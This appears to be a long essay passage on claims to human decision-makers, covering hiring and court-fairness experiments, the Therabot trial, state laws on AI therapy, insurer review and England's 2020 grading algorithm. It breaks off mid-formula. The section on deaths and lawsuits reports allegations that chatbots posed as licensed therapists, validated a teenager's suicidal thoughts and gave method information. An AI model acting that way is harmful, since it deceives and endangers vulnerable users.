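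The example shows that a strict demand for matching reasons is too strong, since it would condemn a conscientious judge. It gives less support for treating judges and machines alike. The judge thought his published reasons were as likely to be right as any others, and he would have dropped them if someone had refuted them. A program that identifies wolves by the snow did not evaluate the reasons someone later attaches to its answer. The argument also applies mainly to judges who must publish an opinion in a hard case. A loan officer, by contrast, can usually admit that an application was borderline.

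Cox also criticizes the better decision argument. She writes that a right to a better decision is "cold comfort" when nobody is sure what "better" is. The usual practice is to choose the most plausible goal and build the machine to pursue it. She argues that this is irrational even if the choice is good, because it ignores how much is at stake if another view is right.

Suppose an agency is designing a program to handle benefit claims that arrive a day late. Its staff are 90% confident in a strict view, which holds that deadlines should be enforced and that paying a late claim is a small wrong, with a weight of 1. They give a 10% chance to a lenient view, which holds that leaving someone without food because their claim was a day late is a grave wrong, with a weight of 50 if the claimant has no other income.

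| Decision | Wrong if the strict view is true (90%) | Wrong if the lenient view is true (10%) | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the claim | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuse the claim | 0 | 50 | 5 |

A program built on the strict view refuses the claim because that view is more probable. But the expected wrong of refusing is more than five times that of paying. The staff should pay whenever refusing would be more than nine times as serious a wrong under the lenient view as paying would be under the strict view. For a claimant with large savings, the wrong of refusing might have a weight of only 2 under the lenient view. Its expected wrong is then 0.2, and the program should refuse. The right decision can therefore differ between claimants even when the staff's confidence in the two views stays the same.

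The calculation assumes that the two views measure wrongs on the same scale. Cox warns that views often don't, and that some may have no scale at all. Someone who thinks that refusing food is simply forbidden may reject any number, including 50. Nobody has a general solution to this problem, but one of her examples avoids it. If the strict view allowed either decision and the lenient view condemned refusing, paying could not be wrong on either view. A program that followed only the strict view might still refuse.

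A defender of the better decision argument could reply that the agency could put the table into the program. The program would take both views into account for every claimant, perhaps more consistently than tired officials would. This is a good reply to the example, and it shows that Cox's objection is to machines with a single fixed goal. She accepts that machines can be built differently, and some computer scientists are working on systems that are uncertain about their goal and ask a person when it is unclear. The objection is also weaker where people agree about the goal. For example, people don't need a theory of justice to say that a program was wrong to predict that someone would miss a court date.

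But the agency has to fill in the table before it meets the claimants, and one of them may reveal something that changes it. She might explain that the form was late because the agency's own website was down, which could make the staff doubt the strict view itself. Huq's point about fixed rules doesn't address this reason to hear her, because her facts may be evidence that the rule is bad even if they are irrelevant under it.

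Cox therefore wants to ask how much to settle in advance, rather than whether a human or a machine decides better. Drivers have to settle a lot beforehand, because there is no time to think when a squirrel runs into the road, and a machine suits that kind of decision. Courts exist partly to deal with hard cases as they arise, so they have more reason to leave questions open. She doesn't claim to know where to draw the line. Article 22 draws it in the same place for the refusal of a phone contract worth 10 euros a month and the refusal of a mortgage, if both count as significant.

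## What applicants and litigants want from an automated decision

Huq suspected that the demand for a human decision is mostly a matter of taste, while Coglianese expected many people to prefer machines. Both claims are partly about what people want, which experiments can test. Some experiments also provide evidence about whether people care about a procedure only because it prevents mistakes.

### A choice between hiring systems

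Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each participant read side-by-side descriptions of eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the system in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before they looked at the data.

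The descriptions covered six features. One was who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who had passed the AI's screening, or a human to whom the AI only made suggestions. Another was the error rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected, which was 10%, 20% or 30%. The remaining four were either available or not:

- a meaningful explanation of the decision
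- an opt-out, which let the applicant ask for a human evaluation from the start
- an appeal, in which a human looked at the application again after a rejection
- an independent audit for bias

The researchers varied each feature at random and independently of the others, so an inaccurate system was as likely as an accurate one to offer an appeal. This let them measure each feature's effect separately. For example, people chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, so offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

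| Change to the system | Increase in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides, with AI help, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 |

On average, human involvement mattered about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections in the worst system, though this doesn't show that most people would accept that trade. The audit, the remedy closest to what Huq recommends, came last. He could fairly reply that an audit protects applicants as a group, so a single applicant may not notice the benefit.

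### Whether appeals matter only for correcting errors

If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it much more when the system is less accurate. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10 of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30.

The value of an appeal changed by only 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates. Failing to find a change doesn't prove that there is none, so Wang and her coauthors had decided beforehand to count any change under 0.05 as negligible, and they tested whether the data ruled out a larger one. The data ruled it out for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit. Explanation, which they analyzed separately, showed the same pattern.

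The advantage of human involvement over AI alone was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Under the error-correction account, it should have grown, since a human should matter more as the machine gets worse. The drop is clear in the probabilities but not statistically significant in a logit model, which works with odds. Probabilities can mislead here because a system that few people choose has little room to become less popular. Wang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise.

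A human can rescue some of the applications an AI would reject if the AI only makes suggestions, but not if it screens first, because the human never sees them. People preferred the first arrangement by 0.030, but this margin did not grow with the error rate, which is further evidence against error correction as the reason for their preference.

Someone who valued an appeal both as a remedy and as a form of respect should still value it more when the system makes more mistakes. The measured change was almost exactly zero, which suggests that many people did not work out what an appeal would do for them. People comparing two columns of features may simply count the advantages in each, which would produce the same result whatever they cared about. Wang and her coauthors mention other possibilities. People may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the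 offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The descriptions left out how often appeals succeeded and how long they took.

The experiment also didn't directly test what people would want from a machine that made no errors, because the lowest error rate anyone saw was 10%. It is reasonable to guess that the value people place on an appeal would stay the same down to an error rate of zero, in which case they would want one even from a perfect machine. But people who had just read that a system never errs might well see no reason for an appeal.

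Survey choices have no consequences for the people making them, so it helps to look at real applicants. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports an experiment with 70,000 people applying for real jobs. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and a third group could choose between the two, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. Nearly four in five of those given the choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions, so this may not contradict the survey result. Many applicants may be happy to talk to a machine as long as a person decides.

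### John Smith and the AI judge

In the first experiment of *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 members of the American public to read a story about a man who loses a case, then rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In one version, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudge on the lens. In another, the court refuses him bail on a marijuana charge, and in a third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

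The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. If it was interpretable, anyone could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor had mattered. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. The gap did not clearly differ between the stories, even between those about a prison sentence and a camera. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.578. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.287 and interpretability by 0.295. Together, these increases almost exactly equal the gap, and the algorithm that offered both was rated about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

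The gap closes only in this uneven comparison. A hearing and an interpretable decision helped human judges about as much as they helped the algorithm, so a judge who offered both stayed ahead of an algorithm that did too. But the comparison is realistic in some courts. Where judges have no time for hearings, the choice may be between a judge who only reads the file and an algorithm that offers a hearing.

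Chen and colleagues also tried to find out why people preferred the human. They asked participants how often the decision-maker would be correct, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12% and voice for only 2%.

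On their reading, people mostly care about "hard" factors that machines could come to match, and the gap might disappear once people learn that the machine is more accurate. This would support the better decision argument, but the analysis provides only limited evidence for it. The researchers measured people's beliefs and did not vary them, so the percentages depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Even with beliefs about accuracy held equal, about 70% of the gap remained.

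Thoroughness is also hard to classify. A judge who considers all the relevant facts will probably make fewer mistakes, but Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that she also owes this to the defendant, even if it doesn't make her more accurate. A participant who gave the algorithm a low score for thoroughness might have had either reason in mind.

### How both findings could be true

The hiring experiment found that features such as appeals kept their value at every error rate, while the courtroom experiments traced much of the human advantage to beliefs about accuracy. These findings are compatible because the participants had different information. The job seekers could read each system's error rate. The courtroom stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate but gave no figures, and participants assumed that the human would be right more often. Without figures, people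 may find a human decision-maker reassuring partly because they expect fewer mistakes. Once they have a figure and believe it, any remaining preference for the human needs another explanation.

Accuracy still mattered in the hiring experiment, where cutting errors had one of the largest effects. The experiment also tested whether the value of an appeal depends on the error rate, which the courtroom experiments did not. The job seekers imagined a decision about themselves, whereas the courtroom participants judged what had happened to John.

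Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found some evidence that accuracy is only part of the explanation. They asked 1,598 Americans about police deployment, school admissions and the placement of refugees. On the same kind of seven-point scale, fully automated decisions scored 4.64 for fairness and purely human ones 4.89. Decisions by a human who always made her own analysis alongside the computer's scored highest, at 5.20. People liked this arrangement partly because they thought it more accurate. But their dislike of full automation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for beliefs about accuracy. This conflicts with the findings of Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, who attributed a large share of the dislike to accuracy. The two teams asked about different decisions and used different samples, and neither varied the beliefs themselves. A better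 test would tell people how accurate each judge was and vary that accuracy.

Huq also suggested that our children may not share the preference for humans. The hiring experiment offers a rough check, because about three quarters of the job seekers said an AI had evaluated them before. Their preference for human involvement was 0.269, compared with 0.282 among the rest, and age had no detectable effect. So experience with these systems doesn't seem to have changed people's minds much yet, although it could over a generation.

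### From preferences to claims

None of this shows that applicants or defendants have a right to what they prefer. An applicant might strongly prefer an interviewer who went to her old school, but no employer owes her one. Nor has a defendant had a real hearing if it couldn't affect the result, even if he goes home satisfied. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that a court could use pointless hearings or false explanations to make an AI judge seem fair.

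A preference supports a claim only if there is a reason to give it weight. An applicant who wants an appeal may think that someone with power over her should have to listen when she says a decision was wrong. Others can assess this reason, and if it is good, the employer should take it seriously even if most applicants never thought of it. The experiments show which reasons people might have and make it less plausible that the demand for a human is trivial, but they can't show that the reasons are good. Wang and colleagues say that respect, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they found. A good audit might remove the distrust, but it would not remove an objection based on dignity.

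Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that a democratic government has to respond in some way to what citizens want from its procedures. Voters may choose to keep human officials, and that choice would give a government a reason to keep them even if nobody already had a right to a human official. An employer doesn't get its authority from its applicants, so the argument doesn't apply to hiring.

Research in legal psychology suggests that people are more likely to obey the law and accept a court's decision if they think the procedure was fair. A court that switched to more accurate machines could therefore lose some of the benefit if people thought the new procedure was less fair and more of them ignored its orders. Perceived fairness has instrumental value in this way, and the better decision argument can take it into account.

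Perceived unfairness may also keep people from using an institution. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring a one-way interview, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer present, cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. In a separate experiment with hypothetical interviews, people thought the recorded format was less fair and expected more competition. The research compares two interview formats, so it doesn't show how people react to a machine's decision.

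Completion rates don't reliably show whether people approve of an automated procedure. *Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports that 75% of invited candidates did not complete an AI interview, but completion seemed to depend mostly on how motivated they were to find a job. In the hiring experiment, 7.8% of people doubted that employers had the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply. Someone who needs work may put up with a procedure she thinks is wrong, and a defendant has no choice.

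If acceptance is the only reason to involve a human, very little involvement may be enough. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people about courts where a human sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Overall, this removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human barely examined the case, but among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. A smaller experiment, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), also found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones. A court that cared only about acceptance would therefore have little reason to give the human reviewer time to read the file. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate.

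## Therapy by chatbot and the laws that reserve it for people

Weizenbaum thought machine psychotherapy would be wrong even if it cured people, though he doubted it could. There is now some evidence that a chatbot can relieve depression and anxiety. Several American states have passed laws that allow only people to provide therapy, mostly for reasons other than his.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing a chatbot called Therabot since 2019, with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. It composes its own replies, whereas some earlier therapy programs relied on scripts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a test of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. Each had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder.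 The researchers gave 106 of them, chosen at random, access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

For eight weeks, participants could type to the chatbot Therabot on their phones whenever they liked, and during the first four weeks the app also prompted them to talk. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression and 31% among people with anxiety. In the eating-disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. The average participant used the app for about six hours, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions.

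These percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, since some people feel better after two months without treatment. Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list helps correct for this, and the Therabot users did better, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). But the comparison can't rule out that users felt better partly because they expected the app to help, since people on the waiting list knew their treatment hadn't started.

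Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of good outpatient therapy. No one in the trial was randomly assigned to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. Users rated their "therapeutic alliance" with Therabot, meaning trust and collaboration, about as highly as patients rate it with human therapists.

Clinicians were involved throughout. The researchers checked conversations against good therapeutic practice and stood ready to step in if someone mentioned suicide or Therabot replied badly. They said this did not happen often. Michael Heinz, who led the study, still said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. Therabot chose its own replies, but the researchers were responsible for them. Because the trial tested a supervised chatbot, it doesn't show how patients would do with an unsupervised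 one. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the researchers' warning that such programs can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

The evidence on older chatbots is weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI therapy, *SB 903* (2026), describes a study of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot, a scripted chatbot, for two weeks had less depression and anxiety. Users of another chatbot, Wysa, were three times as likely to complete their therapy sessions if they used its tools between sessions, though those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. Early studies suggest that these programs help about half as much as a human therapist using cognitive behavioral therapy, which tries to change harmful habits of thought.

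### Deaths and lawsuits

Many people who turn to a chatbot for therapy use one quite unlike Therabot. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reports estimates that one in eight teenagers and young adults asks chatbots for mental health advice. It also describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy. A disclaimer in smaller type tells users to treat everything it says as fiction.

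Several families have sued the companies behind such products. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.ai, alleges that one of its chatbots claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that a fictional psychologist on the same service encouraged his resentment of them, and that he became violent and lost 20 pounds. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at age 16, allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods.

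These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death, because people in great distress are more likely to confide in one. Still, some of the alleged replies would be indefensible whatever their effect. A therapist who discouraged a suicidal boy from talking to his family could lose her license even if nobody could prove that her advice led to his death.

The products in these lawsuits were not built for therapy, so the cases don't show that a program like Therabot is dangerous. But the Therabot trial was too small to show that it is safe. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. At the same rate, an app with 1.5 million users, roughly what Woebot had before it closed its consumer app in 2025, would seriously harm about 1,500 people. Only monitoring after release could detect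 a risk of that size.

California responded to Raine's death with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to tell parents if their child has threatened self-harm. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

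### What the states forbid

Lawmakers who restrict AI therapy cite safety, deception, licensing and the human relationship, often all at once. If a chatbot made no mistakes, the safety concern would disappear. An honest label would deal with deception, and a state could create a license for software, which would leave only the objection about the relationship.

#### Utah

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots but sets rules about deception and privacy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human before a person first uses it, again if the person returns after more than seven days, and whenever the person asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements for other products.

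The law also gives companies a defense against charges of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. To use it, a company must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, file a safety policy with the state, and test that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed person. This test is close to the better decision argument, at least for risk. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot helps as much as a therapist, though the policy must provide for regular reviews of how well the chatbot works. The legislature added that meeting these requirements does not make a chatbot a licensed therapist.

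#### Nevada

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care, or to call one a therapist. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, but not to treat patients directly.

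The arguments for the ban are mostly about deception and licensing. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's association of social workers, which campaigned for the law, objects to "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. But as worded, the law seems to prohibit a chatbot that psychologists spent years designing for depressed patients, while it may allow a general chatbot that the same patients use as a therapist, because nobody programmed it specifically for that purpose. If the aim is safety, the law may remove the better-tested product. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

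#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. Its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified, licensed professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy offered to the public. Therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, decide on treatment independently or detect emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Supporters also wanted to protect therapists' jobs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

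The Illinois law's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a clinical or professional setting, but the rest of the law reads more like ordinary licensing than an attempt to reserve empathy for human beings. It exempts clergy and peer support, in which people who have lived through mental illness encourage others, and neither group needs a therapist's license. The exemption for peers comes closest to Lederberg's idea that compassion requires a human life, though the legislature's stated reason for it was respect for individual choice.

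#### Colorado

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 12, 2026, allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication with a therapist's client only if the therapist is taking part in real time. Reading the conversation afterwards isn't enough. Outside a research study, a therapist who gave a depressed patient Therabot and read the transcripts the next morning would seem to break the law.

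Safety could be the reason for this rule, since a therapist who is present can step in at once, but the rule also ensures that a person is attending to the client. The bill's sponsors gave both reasons. According to Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile cited lawsuits over deaths, and another sponsor said that patients deserve "real, human-centered care".

The duty to be present applies only to therapists. A company may offer the public a chatbot as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as therapy, as equivalent to a licensed person's services, or as confidential in the way a therapist must be. The law therefore guarantees human attention to people who have a therapist, while letting people without one use a chatbot alone. If the legislature had thought therapy by machine wrong in itself, it would presumably have forbidden companies to offer it too.

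#### California

California's Senate Bill 903, which the state senate passed 39 to 0, would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. In EIN Presswire's release *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". The head of the state's psychological association said in the same release that technology should enhance the therapeutic relationship, not replace it. The sponsors also argued that AI lacks clinical judgment and ethical accountability and can't reliably recognize a crisis.

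Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He thought its definitions were so broad that they would harm clinical tools never meant to replace psychotherapy, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He objected in particular to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval" from a clinician (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). But he praised the bill's aims and invited a narrower version, and Padilla has said he will try again.

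The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association had argued that AI psychotherapy was already illegal in the state because the law forbids anyone without a license from providing it. Newsom also signed Assembly Bill 1979, which from January 2027 bars health facilities from letting AI independently perform clinical work reserved for licensed professionals.

### What a therapist gives

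Suppose a daughter phones her father every Sunday. A program that imitated her voice perfectly could cheer him up just as much, but he would still have lost something, because the value of the call lies partly in its coming from her. Some people think that therapy is like this, at least in part. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Part of what a patient gets from therapy is that another person attends to her and comes to understand what she is going through.
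2. A program can bring about the same recovery, and even the same feeling of being understood, without any person attending to her.
3. Therefore a program with equal results gives her something different, and something of value is missing from it.

The argument depends on its first step. A critic could say that a therapist is more like a surgeon than a daughter, because she is paid, sees many patients and ends the session on time. People go to a surgeon for a successful operation, and few want a relationship with her.

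The Therabot trial strengthens this reply. Researchers value the therapeutic alliance largely because they consider it essential to successful treatment. If patients can trust a chatbot and work with it as well as they do with a person, the chatbot may provide whatever the alliance contributes to recovery. Defenders of the first step then have to argue that being understood matters apart from feeling understood. ELIZA showed long ago how easily people can feel understood by a program that doesn't understand them.

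If a woman wrote every week for a year to someone she believed was a therapist, recovered from depression, and then learned that she had been writing to a program, she would probably feel cheated despite her recovery. Part of her complaint would be that someone lied to her, but the lie would matter so much to her because she had thought a person was listening.

If the company had told her from the start, she would not have this complaint, even though her treatment would have involved just as little human attention. This suggests that a patient can reasonably want a relationship with a therapist and also reasonably do without one. She may settle for treatment that lacks it, as she might choose a closer hospital over one with kinder nurses.

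Some patients may even prefer that no person is listening. Jacobson suspects that people were comfortable with Therabot because it would not judge them. A defender of human therapy could answer that acceptance means more from someone who could have judged you. That seems right about shame in particular, and a chatbot can't offer that kind of acceptance. But a man too ashamed to tell anyone what he has done won't get it from a therapist either, and talking to a chatbot might help him work out how to say it.

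### Patients without a therapist

For many patients, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and a lack of providers. The waiting list in the Therabot trial represents the situation of patients who would otherwise go untreated fairly well, though it may be a poor stand-in for therapy.

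The argument about relationships gives no reason to keep a chatbot from patients who have no therapist. A state ban would leave them without a therapist and take away whatever help the program would have given them. Safety could justify a ban if the program might do more harm than no treatment. That has to be shown for each product, and the comparison should include the harm of untreated depression.

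A better objection is that if chatbots are cheap and good enough, governments and insurers may eventually stop paying for people to train and work as therapists, and patients who want a person will find it harder to get one. The philosopher Christine Susienka raises this worry about AI decisions in general in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that turning to AI because people are slow or scarce weakens the incentive to hire and train them.

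Starting in January 2027, a companion law in Colorado will forbid health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, according to the National Law Review. This prevents plans from cutting costs by covering a chatbot in place of a therapist, but it also means that people whose plan has no therapist available must pay for any chatbot themselves. The state could have let plans cover chatbots if they also offered a human therapist within a fixed time. That would have protected patients who want a person without making it harder for others to use a chatbot.

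If a patient could see a therapist and still picks the machine, the relationship argument gives her a reason to reconsider. But it is hard to see how it could justify forbidding her choice, since the relationship is valuable mainly to her. Susienka herself does not want to stop people who want AI judges from having them. She adds that if many people want to replace human decision-makers with AI, we should ask what has gone wrong between people.

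States restrict such choices anyway. In Illinois, an adult can't hire an unlicensed human therapist either, even if she fully understands the risk. The usual justification is that patients can't easily tell good treatment from bad, and someone with severe depression may be unable to look for something better. This safety argument weakens as the evidence for a program improves, and it is strongest for teenagers and people in crisis.

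To make an informed choice, a patient needs to know not only that she is talking to software but also whether anyone has tested the program on people like her, whether a clinician reads the conversations, and who is responsible if it fails. Utah's law covers some of this by requiring a company that wants the legal defense to explain the chatbot's abilities and limits. The "Psychologist" character's disclaimer tells users that the character is an AI, but calling its advice fiction mainly suggests that the company doesn't want to be responsible for it.

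### When an insurer refuses to pay

Consent makes a therapy chatbot acceptable for many adults, but a patient doesn't choose to have her insurer review claims with software. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer may check whether it is medically necessary, which the industry calls utilization review. If the insurer decides it isn't, the patient may have to go without. She usually can't change insurers in time, and the insurer saves money by refusing to pay.

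One of Susienka's main examples is a person whose insurer won't cover a life-saving treatment. She argues that this person deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". Her argument runs as follows:

1. Every person is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply because they are human moral agents.
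2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will do to them.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it isn't self-conscious, has no emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Therefore a life-changing decision by AI alone denies the person this respect, even if every human expert would have decided the same way.

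The gap she describes differs from a responsibility gap because it can exist when there is no harm and nothing to blame anyone for. Her objection is meant to hold even if the machine makes no errors, as the objection about relationships does.

She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose something. A doctor who only passes on a program's results may stop asking whether the rule behind them is good. If a plan covers a drug only after two cheaper ones have failed, a doctor who has to refuse it to a worsening patient may start to object to the rule. This point is at least partly instrumental, because the doctor's objection could lead to a better rule.

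Some of Susienka's reasons are weaker than her conclusion. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from statistics, but a doctor who knows that a drug fails in 95% of similar patients knows something relevant to the next one. A fairer claim is that the patient's own circumstances may also matter and that someone should look at them, as the duties of consideration require. She also relies heavily on the special duties that doctors have toward their own patients, but an insurer's reviewing doctor has never met the patient and works for the company that would have to pay.

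It is also unclear what bearing the weight of a decision adds to answerability. A reviewer could read the whole file, reach a sound decision, phone the patient to explain it and take responsibility for it, yet feel nothing. Susienka thinks we ought to feel something when we make such decisions, and many people would fault the reviewer's character. But it is hard to say that the patient got less than she could claim, and she may have no way to tell what he felt. Her claim is more convincing if it is about what the reviewer does: he should read her file, judge it for himself and tell her the result as his own decision.

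Alabama, California, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws that forbid health plans from using AI for clinical decisions without involving a clinician, according to the National Law Review. The Colorado and Georgia laws take effect in January 2027. Members of Congress introduced two similar bills in 2026, one for employer and other group plans and the other for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance program for older people.

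A reviewer can be "involved" in a decision without examining it closely. Someone who signs 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, too little to read a complicated file. Susienka doubts that human oversight is enough, because reviewers come under pressure to agree with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

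Nothing in her argument stops software from preparing the decision, though. What she objects to is reporting a program's conclusion without making it one's own. A clinician who studied the file and agreed with the program could still endorse the refusal. Her conclusion is also limited: she defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and leaves it to public debate to settle which ones. (She lists Huq among the supporters of such a right, but he argues against it.)

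The argument also applies much more to refusals than to approvals. A patient who hears within a minute that her insurer will pay has little reason to want a person to take responsibility for the decision. A plan could let software approve claims automatically and send every likely refusal to a clinician with time to read it. Patients would keep most of the benefit of fast decisions. Wrong approvals would cost the insurer money, which gives it a reason to keep the software accurate.

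The same arrangement might work for the screening that Newsom worried about. A clinic's software may sort people who ask for help by urgency, and they don't choose that either. The Los Angeles Times reports that the union representing many of California's mental health workers has filed a complaint accusing the health company Kaiser Permanente of using an algorithm for this. In response to SB 903, TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that requiring a clinician at this stage slows down tools that help patients reach care. That is a good objection to having a clinician approve every result, but a weak one to having a clinician check before the software tells someone she can wait or doesn't qualify.

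Clinicians also need to be able to disagree with the software without risking their jobs. Another California bill, Assembly Bill 2575, would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding an AI system, according to Holland & Knight. It would also have made it harder for AI companies to escape liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override the system. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 903, saying its standard of proof was impractical and the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes.

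## The algorithm that set England's exam grades in 2020

In summer 2020, exam boards in England used a statistical model to overrule teachers, lowering about two in five of the A-level grades that schools had submitted.

### Why there were no exams

Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams at 16 and A levels at 18. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of COVID-19. According to *Consultation decisions*, a document on the new arrangements, the government promised grades based on "the best available evidence" and said anyone unhappy with a grade could sit an exam once schools reopened. It also directed Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, to keep national results close to those of earlier years as far as possible.

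Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes how teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got in each subject. They also ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so the grades were too high overall.

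Ofqual was more worried about differences between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a pupil with strict teachers would lose out to an equally good pupil with lenient ones. It therefore told the exam boards to keep the teachers' rankings but ignore their grades, except in smaller classes.

### From past results to grades

For each school and subject, the model predicted how many pupils should get each grade, and the exam boards gave out those grades in rank order. The A-level prediction started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. The boards adjusted it if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier pupils had. The formula was:

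*P*ₖⱼ = *c*ₖⱼ + *r*ⱼ(*q*ₖⱼ − *p*ₖⱼ)

Here *k* is a grade and *j* is a school. The other symbols are:

- *P*ₖⱼ, the predicted share of this year's pupils who get grade *k* or higher
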